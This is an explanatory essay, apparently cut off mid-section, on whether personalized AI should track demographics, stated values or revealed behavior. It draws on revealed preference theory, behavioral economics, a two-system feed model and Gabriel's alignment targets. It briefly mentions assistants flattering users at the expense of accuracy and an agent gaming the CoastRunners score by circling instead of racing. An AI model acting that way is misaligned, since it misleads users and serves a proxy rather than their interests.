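# Demographics, Stated Values or Revealed Behavior: What Should Personalized AI Track?

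## Three things a personalized AI system can track, and how to compare them

Personalization means using information about an individual user to adapt an AI system's output to that user. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, do this, and assistants built on language models increasingly do too. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial products that carry information about a user from one session to the next. A personalized system can track the groups a person belongs to, the values the person states, or the preferences that the person's behavior reveals. Choosing among these is part of the problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want or would want on reflection.

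Take an invented user: a 34-year-old nurse who asks an assistant whether to accept a better-paid job in another city.

If the assistant has only her demographics, it compares the raise with the rent. It then discusses schools and childcare because many 34-year-old women have children or plan to, but she has none and doesn't want any.

Suppose the system has a note she typed into the settings six months ago, saying that she puts family first, values time over money, and wants work where she can see patients recover. Now it starts its answer with the distance to her parents, asks about shifts and the ward, and discusses the salary near the end.

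Or suppose the system has a record of her behavior. For a month, she has opened apartment listings in the new city most evenings, spent a long time on salary tables, and given her highest ratings to short, cheerful answers that agreed with her. Based on that record, the system would give her a short, cheerful answer telling her to go.

A sensible friend might give any of these three answers, but each rests on a different guess: that she resembles her group, that a general note settles this particular case, or that she wants what she looks at.

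### The terms

Demographics are group memberships such as age, gender, ethnicity, country, religion or party. Stated values are general principles or priorities that a person reports, in a questionnaire or in their own words. A stated preference is a narrower report of what the person wants in a particular case, as when the nurse types "give me the drawbacks first."

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, such as their choices, clicks, time spent and purchases. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, in which choosing one option over another indicates a preference for it. The paper also gives the standard objections that people's choices can mislead because they are not fully rational, and that people misreport what they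 want, partly because the wording of a question can sway their answers. A stated-revealed gap is a difference between what people say they want and what their behavior implies. The nurse has such a gap if she writes that time matters more than money and then spends her evenings on salary tables.

A value profile describes one person's values, but what it measures depends on where it comes from. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses people's own questionnaire answers to score them on each of 19 values, then turns the scores into labels running from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority." A model can also infer a profile from a person's ratings, in which case the profile measures behavior, even though it is worded in terms of values.

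### Where ratings of AI answers belong

Much of the evidence about assistants consists of ratings, in which a person scores an answer or picks the best of several. A rating is deliberate, because someone asked for an opinion, but it is also an immediate reaction to one piece of text, and the rater may not know which features of the text caused it. Some researchers therefore treat ratings as stated values, while others treat the same ratings as revealed behavior.

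Papers that use PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people, classify its ratings differently. Participants first scored from 0 to 100 how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in an AI model. Then they wrote prompts, read answers from up to four models at a time, and rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect." *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which introduced the dataset, uses "stated preferences" for the survey and "contextual preferences" for what people express in the conversations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, call the ratings revealed preferences. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later. They treat ratings as explicit measures and keep the term "behavioural signals" for things like which model a participant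 wrote to first and how much they typed.

Ratings get different labels because studies compare them with different things. Compared with a survey about AI in general, a rating looks like behavior, because it responds to something concrete and a researcher has to infer from many ratings how much weight the person gives to length or tone. The same rating looks like a stated opinion when the alternative is a count of typed characters. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) likewise uses "revealed preferences" for judgments that researchers asked for. Participants compared situations in which they might want help with drafting, and the researchers checked the pattern in those comparisons against the participants' own rankings of factors such as urgency and effort.

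*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) distinguishes *elicited* judgments, which a researcher asks for, from *found* judgments, which people make anyway in the course of life, such as awarding a prize or accepting a paper. The nurse's evenings on the listings site count as found judgments. Her ratings of AI answers are elicited, but they concern particular answers, unlike her note about family and time. Ratings therefore fall between stated and revealed preference, so it is safest to call them ratings.

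They may also reveal no existing preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people with no opinion on a question will usually give an answer if a researcher asks for one, and that others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. The researchers expect ratings to be sound when two answers differ clearly in quality. They worry about judgments of values, where personalization has the largest role.

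### How the information reaches the model

A language model computes its answer from its input text and its weights, the numbers set during training. So information about a user must be supplied as input text or as a change to the weights.

The simpler way is to give the model this information as text. Before the nurse's question reaches the model, software adds a few lines above it describing the user as a 34-year-old woman who works as a nurse. The model then answers based on all of that text, much as if she had typed the lines herself. Kirk and colleagues built one such prompt from age, gender, employment status and similar facts. For a richer one, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, condense each participant's demographics, self-description, past conversations and ratings into a brief prose profile, which they added to the prompt alongside the raw demographics.

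Assistants store users' history so that people don't have to retype it for every question. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* separates custom instructions, the direct guidance a user writes, from memory, which the system assembles from past chats and other sources. Less of what ChatGPT stores now depends on a user asking for it. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the April 2024 version saved notes during a chat and depended on strong cues such as "remember." In April 2025 the company added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles its own account of the user, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system on that process.

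When a question arrives, software selects the stored items that seem relevant. A template in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows the last step, in which the model receives the custom instructions, then the twenty memories most similar to the question, with a direction to use only the relevant ones. A more aggressive variant directs the model to always look for a connection to the user's life. With the same memories, the nurse might get advice about moving under the first template, and moving advice that keeps returning to her half marathon under the second.

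Companies also decide what a system may store. By default, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves nothing on race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or health, which leaves out much of any demographic profile. Google's system draws on more personal data. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes how it searches the emails, photos and histories a user has chosen to connect, then selects and condenses the relevant pieces to fit within the text the model can handle at once, a step called "context packing."

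Preference fine-tuning changes a language model's weights by training it further on people's judgments of which answer is better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and their comparisons train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Further training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers. The procedure treats every comparison as a noisy sample of one stable preference, so it counts differences in what raters want as noise.

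Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without the separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_1$ and a rejected answer $y_2$, it adjusts the model $\pi$ so as to raise

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. The preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured from where each started. Kirk and colleagues trained one model this way on everybody's ratings pooled, with no information about who was asking. For a personalized version they gave each participant ten learned vectors, which software puts ahead of the prompt in the place where words would go. Training tunes the vectors to that participant's own comparisons. No one can read them as a claim about the person, and a newcomer with no ratings gets a generic set.

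The kind of information and its route into the model are therefore separate choices, and experiments often vary both at once. If fine-tuning on ratings beats a prompt full of demographics, the reason may be the ratings or the fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) expects working systems to combine the routes, using prompts for the immediate context and training for stable long-term preferences. Gârbacea would also keep some things the same for everyone, including factual accuracy. For example, the nurse's values should not change the typical rent a system reports for the new city.

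### Target and signal

A target is what the designer wants the system to satisfy, and the standard for judging its success. A signal is information that helps estimate the target. The same data can be either. If the designer wants to serve the values the nurse would say she holds, and uses her clicks to infer them, her stated values are the target and her behavior is a signal. If the designer instead trains the system to win her next click, her clicks are both the target and a signal.

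Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, model how to infer what Twitter users value from their behavior. Let $V$ be 1 if a user values a post and 0 if not. $V$ can't be observed, so they argue that the platform should maximize $P(V=1 \mid \text{behaviors})$, the probability that the user values the post given how they interacted with it. Behavior alone cannot determine this probability, because people also reply to posts that make them angry. The designer therefore picks an *anchor*, an action whose meaning seems safe to assume. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users almost never value a post when they click it. With some further assumptions about how the actions depend on one another, the data then determine how strongly a click, reply or retweet indicates value. The anchor is in effect a stated preference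 about one post, and a different anchor would give "value" a different meaning. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly estimates two hidden quantities, enrichment and temptation, from behavior and explicit feedback.

Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might infer that the user loves golf, when they are only there because they love their son. The user can override that inference by telling Gemini, "I don't like golf."

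Demographics are nearly always a signal about what an individual user wants. When a 34-year-old woman asks about her job, hardly anyone wants the assistant to satisfy 34-year-old women in general. But an evaluation can still make the group the target. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) measures agreement with group-average values. Demographic profiles improved that agreement for most models, but the same improvement could make responses worse for someone who differs from her group. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) distinguishes forecasting how a country's people would answer a survey from answering a user who lives there.

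### Two tests

The prediction test measures how well some information about a person predicts that person's later choices or ratings. A researcher holds back part of the record, fits a model to the rest, and counts how often the model correctly predicts what the person picked. The fair comparison is with a model that has no information about the individual, since most people prefer a good answer to a bad one and a model can predict that without knowing who they are. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* warns that a recommender can also improve its predictions by making its users more predictable, so accuracy that rises over the months may partly reflect the system's own influence.

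The endorsement test measures how well the result agrees with reflective endorsement, which is what a person stands by after considering it with adequate information and time. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) describes a similar idea, "considered preferences", as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Reflective endorsement differs from an ideal preference, which is what a person wishes they wanted rather than what they feel drawn to now. The nurse may wish she longed for a new city but, after careful thought, stand by staying where she is.

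*Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes time in the definition by measuring a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events by the preferences they hold at the end. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would then judge that some readily available change would have been better. But the system may have helped shape those final preferences.

A signal can do very well on prediction and badly on endorsement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who watches the guest's hand can predict with great confidence that the guest will take another chip, but refilling the bowl may be a mistake because the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. In the paper's model, an impulsive self takes the next item whenever it appeals, and a forward-looking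 self decides only when it doesn't. Users can then have long sessions that benefit them little, even on a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare. The host could safely refill a bowl of salad, so the problem is interpreting all consumption the same way.

Engagement ranking orders content by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, linger or share, and it runs the same risk as the host, but at scale. Assistants run a similar risk through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. If the nurse gives high ratings to answers that agree with her, her ratings will correctly predict that she will like being told to go. Asking people for their reasons doesn't fully solve the problem. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) notes that people can often report an intuitive preference without having access to the process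 that produced it, and recommends adding self-reports to behavioral data rather than replacing it.

No instrument reads off reflective endorsement directly, so studies rely on stand-ins:

- Feeling better off. Researchers ask users after a session whether it left them better off. The reply comes while a pleasant exchange is still fresh and before any advice has had consequences.
- Time well spent. The phrase leaves the standard to the respondent. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and "well spent" has the same looseness: one person hears productive, another restful.
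- Regret. It depends on luck as well as on the decision. If the new hospital closes her ward in the spring, the nurse may regret a move that she had every reason to make.
- Revised choices. Researchers put the same question again after a delay, or after the person has acted on the answer, as in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), where participants often changed their first ratings. But someone with no settled view will also answer differently the second time. To tell the two apart, a study needs a comparison group that answers twice with nothing new to consider.

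## Economic theory: what choices can show about preferences

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 to study consumer demand without relying on utility, the satisfaction a person gets from a good. Most economists of the time thought utility was impossible to measure, and Samuelson was not trying to find out what people really want. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how he tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. He got part of the way, and Houthakker finished the derivation in 1950. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function, which Samuelson had wanted to do without, from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use these methods to predict choices they haven't observed, much as a recommender system uses a click history.

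### What consistency establishes

The method starts with purchases at known prices. Write $p^t$ for the prices in week $t$ and $x^t$ for the bundle of goods a shopper buys that week, so that $p^t \cdot x^t$ is the amount spent. If another bundle $x^s$ would have cost no more, the shopper could have had it and passed it up. In the terms of *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), $x^t$ is then *directly revealed preferred* to $x^s$:

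$$p^t \cdot x^s \le p^t \cdot x^t.$$

A shopper who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C also reveals, through this chain, a preference for A over C. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictory chains. If the shopper's choices reveal a preference for $x^t$ over $x^s$, directly or through a chain, the shopper must not have bought $x^s$ when $x^t$ was strictly cheaper.

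Suppose a smoker spends 100 dollars a week on cinema tickets and cigarettes. In the first week a ticket costs 10 dollars and a pack costs 20, and she buys two tickets and four packs. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys one ticket and eight packs. Her first purchase would have cost only 80 dollars at the second week's prices, so she has revealed a preference for the second purchase. She couldn't have afforded the second purchase in the first week, when it would have cost 170 dollars, so her earlier choice doesn't contradict that preference and she passes the consistency test.

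Now suppose she instead buys four tickets and two packs in the second week. That bundle would have cost 80 dollars in the first week, and the first week's bundle would cost 80 dollars in the second. Each week she could have bought the other bundle and had 20 dollars left over, but she turned it down. Her choices therefore reveal that she prefers each bundle to the other, which is a contradiction, so she fails the test.

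Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is a continuous utility function, increasing in every good, that each purchase maximizes within its budget. The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) constructs the function step by step. It gives each purchase a score $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$, which works as the value of an extra dollar that week. For every pair of purchases the numbers must satisfy

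$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\,(p^t \cdot x^s - p^t \cdot x^t).$$

In the passing case, scores of 0 for the first week and 20 for the second, with both values of $\lambda$ set to 1, satisfy the two conditions, which become $20 \le 0 + 70$ and $0 \le 20 - 20$. The utility of any bundle is then the smaller of its cost at the first week's prices minus 100 and its cost at the second week's prices minus 80. In the failing case, no scores work because each purchase would have to score lower than the other.

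Many other functions fit the same purchases. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) points out that if any utility function without a satiation point fits a set of purchases, so does a concave one, in which extra units add less and less utility. Such purchases therefore can't refute diminishing returns. Real shoppers also fail the consistency test to different degrees. Afriat's later efficiency index measures how far budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear, and it is 0.8 for the failing smoker.

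These tests compare choices with one another, not with a right answer. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because it allows evaluation without labeled data. But it also means a perfect score is no evidence that the choices are good for the chooser. The consistent smoker bought twice as many cigarettes when the price halved, and her utility function ranks the second week above the first. It would do so even if she said she wanted to quit, as 70% of American smokers do, according to figures cited in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008).

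### Motives and beliefs behind a choice

Amartya Sen raised a broader objection in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. Economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize their view of what should be done, and describe their actual choices. Sen asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

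Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that the argument rests on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. In Sen's example, if the thought of someone else's torture makes you ill, you act from sympathy in trying to stop it, and you will feel better if you succeed. If the thought leaves you no worse off but you believe torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for them. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's conclusion that personal welfare may be just one of the considerations a person balances in making a choice.

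Commitment is a serious problem for using choices to measure welfare, but much less of one for using them to estimate reflective endorsement. Suppose the nurse turns down the better-paid job because she feels she owes it to her parents to stay close. Staying may not be what would make her happiest, yet she may stand by the choice completely.

Manners can make sensible choices look inconsistent. In a 1993 example from Sen, a dinner guest sees one apple left in a bowl and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. The guest's choice between an apple and nothing reverses, even though the guest's tastes and manners stay the same.

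False beliefs also make it harder to infer preferences from choices. In Beck's example, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. A platform makes the same mistake when it counts a click on a misleading headline as interest in the article.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a modest version of revealed preference, in which a preference in an economic model only describes a pattern in someone's choices, without any claim about what is going on in their head. People act from habit, impulse, duty or long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how they choose. A theory that leaves out the mechanism can cover all these cases, and researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons.

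Thoma's main example is a person who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both days into one consistent ranking, an economist has to describe the options in great detail, such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". Hardly anyone has desires that detailed. Thoma concludes that the ranking is not a list of desires, though an observer can use it to infer simpler ones, such as liking coffee and wanting to stay calm.

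Thoma's one concession about the mind is that economists must describe the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs, and should include any feature whose perceived presence would change the choice. Described this way, Sam chose a spoonful of avocado cream and the guest declined *the last* apple, which resolves both puzzles. Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choice because they care about it, so the economist is using information about motives without calling it that.

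Beck also notes that someone who observes the coffee drinker only on days without meetings will record that she always prefers coffee. That record is accurate for the days observed but predicts poorly what she will choose on the morning of the meeting. This point applies strongly to personalization, since users often bring an assistant situations that its records don't cover. Thoma's defense also does little to support treating choices as a target. If a preference is only a pattern in what a person does, a designer still needs a reason to think the person is better off when the pattern continues.

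### When choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They see no reason to question a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they do question a worker's choice to put all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, because surveyed workers rate such stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. They name five conditions that make a gap between revealed and normative preferences more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and consequences spread over time. Most of their evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer.

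The default had the largest effect. At four companies, 25% to 43% of employees were in the savings plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Complexity also discouraged people from joining, with participation 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. At two firms, offering a single ready-made combination of savings rate and investments raised participation by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though employees could still choose any other combination.

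Experience corrects some errors. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and after each fee the chance of paying it again the next month drops by a third, so most of them were evidently paying late by mistake rather than by choice. But people can't practice some decisions, such as when to retire. Marketing helps explain why funds that track the same index of American shares charge fees that differ tenfold.

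The preferences a person's choices reveal can depend on when she makes them. Suppose a task costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and a person gives everything in the future half its weight. In advance, both the effort and the benefit are discounted, so the task is worth $-\tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(6) = 1$ and she plans to do it. When the day comes, the effort counts in full and the task is worth $-4 + \tfrac12(6) = -1$, so she doesn't do it. An assistant that learned from her calendar would infer the opposite preference from one that learned from what she did that day, even though both learned from choices she really made.

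Beshears and colleagues think economists should keep using behavior to infer preferences. They propose six methods to be used together: modeling people's errors explicitly, requiring people to make an active choice, giving more weight to experienced choosers, averaging over many people so that random errors cancel, asking people what they want, and consulting people with relevant training. Self-reports, which economists have traditionally dismissed, can provide information that behavior doesn't. For example, a researcher can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat, while behavior shows only what she orders. When the six methods conflict, Beshears and colleagues would have the government leave people to choose for themselves.

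Laibson (2010) gives figures that show how hard it is to find the normative preference. After a year at a typical firm, 40% of employees are in the retirement plan if they have to sign up, 50% if signing up takes one check mark, 70% if the firm requires a decision, and 90% if it enrolls them automatically. All four figures come from what people chose, so choices alone don't show which figure reflects what people should have.

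Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a form of welfare economics that describes each choice by its options and its *ancillary conditions*, such as the default, the wording or the time of the decision. These conditions may affect what a person chooses but should not affect how good the result is. In their theory, one option is unambiguously better than a second if the person never picks the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If changing the conditions reverses the choice, neither option ranks above the other.

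If the employees are alike in all four cases and a default only ever moves people toward the default option, Laibson's figures imply that 40 percent enroll and 10 percent stay out whatever the firm does. By this theory, each of these groups is better off with what it chooses. The theory doesn't determine which option is better for the remaining half, whose choice depends on what the firm does.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to shrink that group by discarding choices made when the person's judgment was impaired, for example because they misunderstood the options. But the analyst then needs evidence about which choices were errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the wider project of removing errors from preferences. They argue that it assumes each person contains a rational agent whose settled preferences are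 hidden by faulty psychology. If someone's preferences always depend on context, there may be no underlying preferences to recover.

### Separating goals from errors

Even if such preferences exist, behavior alone can't identify them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person with two hidden parts. The *reward function* $R$ gives the value of each action in each situation. The *planner* $p$ turns those values into a *policy* $\pi$, a rule for what the person does in every situation, so that $p(R) = \pi$. All of the person's biases are in the planner. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action.

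That knowledge puts no limit on the person's goals. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, if only one that ignores the rewards and produces that policy regardless. Take the nurse, who opens apartment listings every evening when she could read a novel:

| Value of the listings | Value of the novel | Her planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest value | Opens the listings |
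| −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest value | Opens the listings |
| 0 | 0 | Opens the listings whatever the values are | Opens the listings |

A helpful system would show her more listings if the first row were true and hide them if the second were. If the third were true, showing or hiding them would make no difference. Observing her evenings for another year wouldn't reveal which row is true, because all three correctly predict what she does every evening.

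The second row seems absurd, but it can't be ruled out by preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists usually deal with absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together. By that measure, all three rows are among the simplest accounts, because each is little more than a copy of the policy. A realistic account is longer because it has to include people's actual biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine.

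The researchers argue, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are longer. They do prove that, in a reasonable programming language, reversing both the goals and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. So favoring simpler accounts can't even establish whether a person wants something or its opposite.

In daily life, though, people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and hope that a few modest ones plus enough data will suffice. For example, if we assume that people do better at getting what they want than they would by acting at random, we can rule out the second and third rows. That leaves the first, in which the nurse is perfectly rational, but the case of the smoker who wants to quit has already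 cast doubt on that reading of behavior.

To learn more about preferences from choices, an observer needs assumptions about particular errors. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) considers actions that people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. If we assume that nobody wants to pay ten times the fee for the same portfolio, buying the expensive index fund is a mistake of this kind.

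A wrong assumption about how people's choices relate to their preferences can be worse than none, because it leads to confident errors. A common one is that people make random mistakes but are more likely to choose what they value more. Under this assumption, occasional mistakes average out, but a mistake that someone repeats every evening looks like a strong preference. The usual reward models in preference fine-tuning are based on the same assumption about raters.

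Data about how a person decides can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see her reasoning and understood what each step meant could tell which goal she had. In everyday life, people usually ask instead and assume that the answer is reasonably accurate.

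### The two-system model of a feed

Kleinberg and colleagues, whose party host kept refilling the chips, apply an explicit assumption about error to online platforms. They call the impulsive self system 1 and the forward-looking self system 2, and they stipulate that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. Four numbers then describe a visit to a feed:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
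- $W$ is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- $q$, the *span*, is the chance after each item that system 2 is still interested.
- $p$, the *moreishness*, is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user goes on to the next without deciding to.

A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item, and this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that the user gets nothing from the feed and loses $W$ per item, but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are

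$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the second expression is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away. Now set $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.9$, and let the platform make its content more moreish:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
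| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

Between the first row and the fourth, engagement nearly doubles while the user loses nine-tenths of the value. In an experiment that measured session length, every step would look like an improvement until the user abruptly left. A platform that chooses $p$ to maximize session length ends up at 10/11, where the user views 20 items and gains nothing.

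The platform could also have reached 19 items per visit by making content that stays interesting for longer. With $p = 0$ and $q$ raised to 18/19, users still view 19 items on average, but the net value to them is 19. Average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell whether users received a value of 1 or 19.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since items that are hard to stop watching may also be better. If $\bar v$ rises with $p$ in the same example, so that $\bar v = 2 + p$, the user's value climbs from 10 to nearly 15 at a moreishness of about 0.68, then falls to zero at about 0.95. Engagement and value can also diverge without impulse. People spend longer on a long series of instructional videos than on a short one that would have taught them the same thing, because it takes them longer to get what they came for.

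Several kinds of extra data would distinguish the two versions of the 19-item feed. The most direct approach is to ask users how long they wanted to stay. Users of the moreish feed wanted 10 items and viewed 19, and setting the 9 unwanted items equal to $p/(1-p)$ gives $p = 0.9$. Users of the other feed wanted all 19. The platform can also ask users after each visit how worthwhile it was, and compare their answers with the length of the visit. On the moreish feed a visit's average net value is 1 whatever its length, while on the other feed every additional item adds 1.

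Behavior outside the session helps too. People differ in what else they could be doing, and those with better alternatives give up on a moreish feed first. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the platform should suspect that its content has become harder to leave rather than better. The platform can also insert a break. Users who are still interested will carry on, while those who stayed only because of system 1 get a chance to leave, so many departures at the break are a sign of high moreishness. Conversely, if autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

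None of these measures would make a good target by itself. A platform could eliminate unwanted time by driving everyone away, and in the example where better items are also more moreish, the user gets the most value when some of the time is unwanted. Platforms also have far less survey data than click data. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys mainly to find out for which kinds of content engagement and value rise together, and relying on behavioral data for those kinds.

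## Philosophical arguments: which target deserves authority

In their model of a feed, Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the forward-looking self's preferences are the user's actual ones. This makes the algebra possible, but a company that builds an assistant on it should justify the choice to its users, and more data about them won't provide that justification. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people can be mistaken in both what they do and what they believe, so studying them isn't enough to work out what a system ought to do. Training the system on examples of good conduct doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the examples.

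### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel lists six things an AI system could align with, and finds something wrong with each of them.

*Instructions* are the simplest target, but they can be taken too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. Researchers trained an AI agent to maximize its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

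A system that follows *expressed intentions* does what the person meant. This requires a good grasp of language and culture, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on this. But people's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and a fast system will face choices its user has formed no intention about.

*Revealed preferences* are practical because the system can observe them and act without waiting for directions. Gabriel repeats the problem from the last section, that many different goals fit the same behavior, and adds that behavior contains almost no information about rare situations such as emergencies. The deeper objection is that nobody has explained why revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious.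 They also adapt their preferences to what they can get. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's remark that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations than others." After ten years of working every weekend, the nurse may have stopped looking at jobs that leave weekends free, and an assistant that learned from her searches would stop showing them to her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

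*Informed preferences* are what the person would want if they were rational and had the facts. Using them as the target removes many errors, but to correct for what people actually do, the designer has to decide what counts as an error. It also leaves some bad goals in place. On David Hume's view of reason, a perfectly informed person who reasons flawlessly about means can still pursue any end, including self-harm. Other philosophers hold that some ends are irrational in themselves, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but Gabriel considers that idea of rationality too contested to build on.

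People disagree less about *well-being*, which includes health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. Gabriel would require, as a boundary condition, that AI not act against human interests. But stealing may be in my interest, and that doesn't entitle me to steal or to have a machine steal for me. A list of one person's interests also doesn't settle trade-offs between people, or whether animals and future generations count.

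The remaining target is *values*, which Gabriel defines as what the system morally ought to do, according to an individual or a society. Gabriel prefers this target because moral principles can combine the others. For example, a system could follow its user's directions except where doing so would harm someone else. But someone still has to decide which principles to use and who gets to choose them. Since reasonable people disagree about morality, even a company that had found the true moral theory would be imposing it on everyone else. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could each endorse on reflection, and considers three ways to find them: existing agreement on human rights, a hypothetical choice by people who don't know their own place in society, and fair methods of adding up individual views.

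These values differ from the ones in a user's profile. When the nurse writes that she puts family first, she is not proposing a principle for governing AI. Gabriel's shared principles limit what an assistant may do for anyone, but a designer still has to decide what it should try to do for her within those limits. Group membership is not one of the six targets.

Much of the technical literature overlooks these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

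### The case against starting from preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this habit "preferentist." For a system with one user, the preferentist view is that the system should satisfy that user's preferences as far as possible. They think this view wrongly treats preferences as the starting point, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

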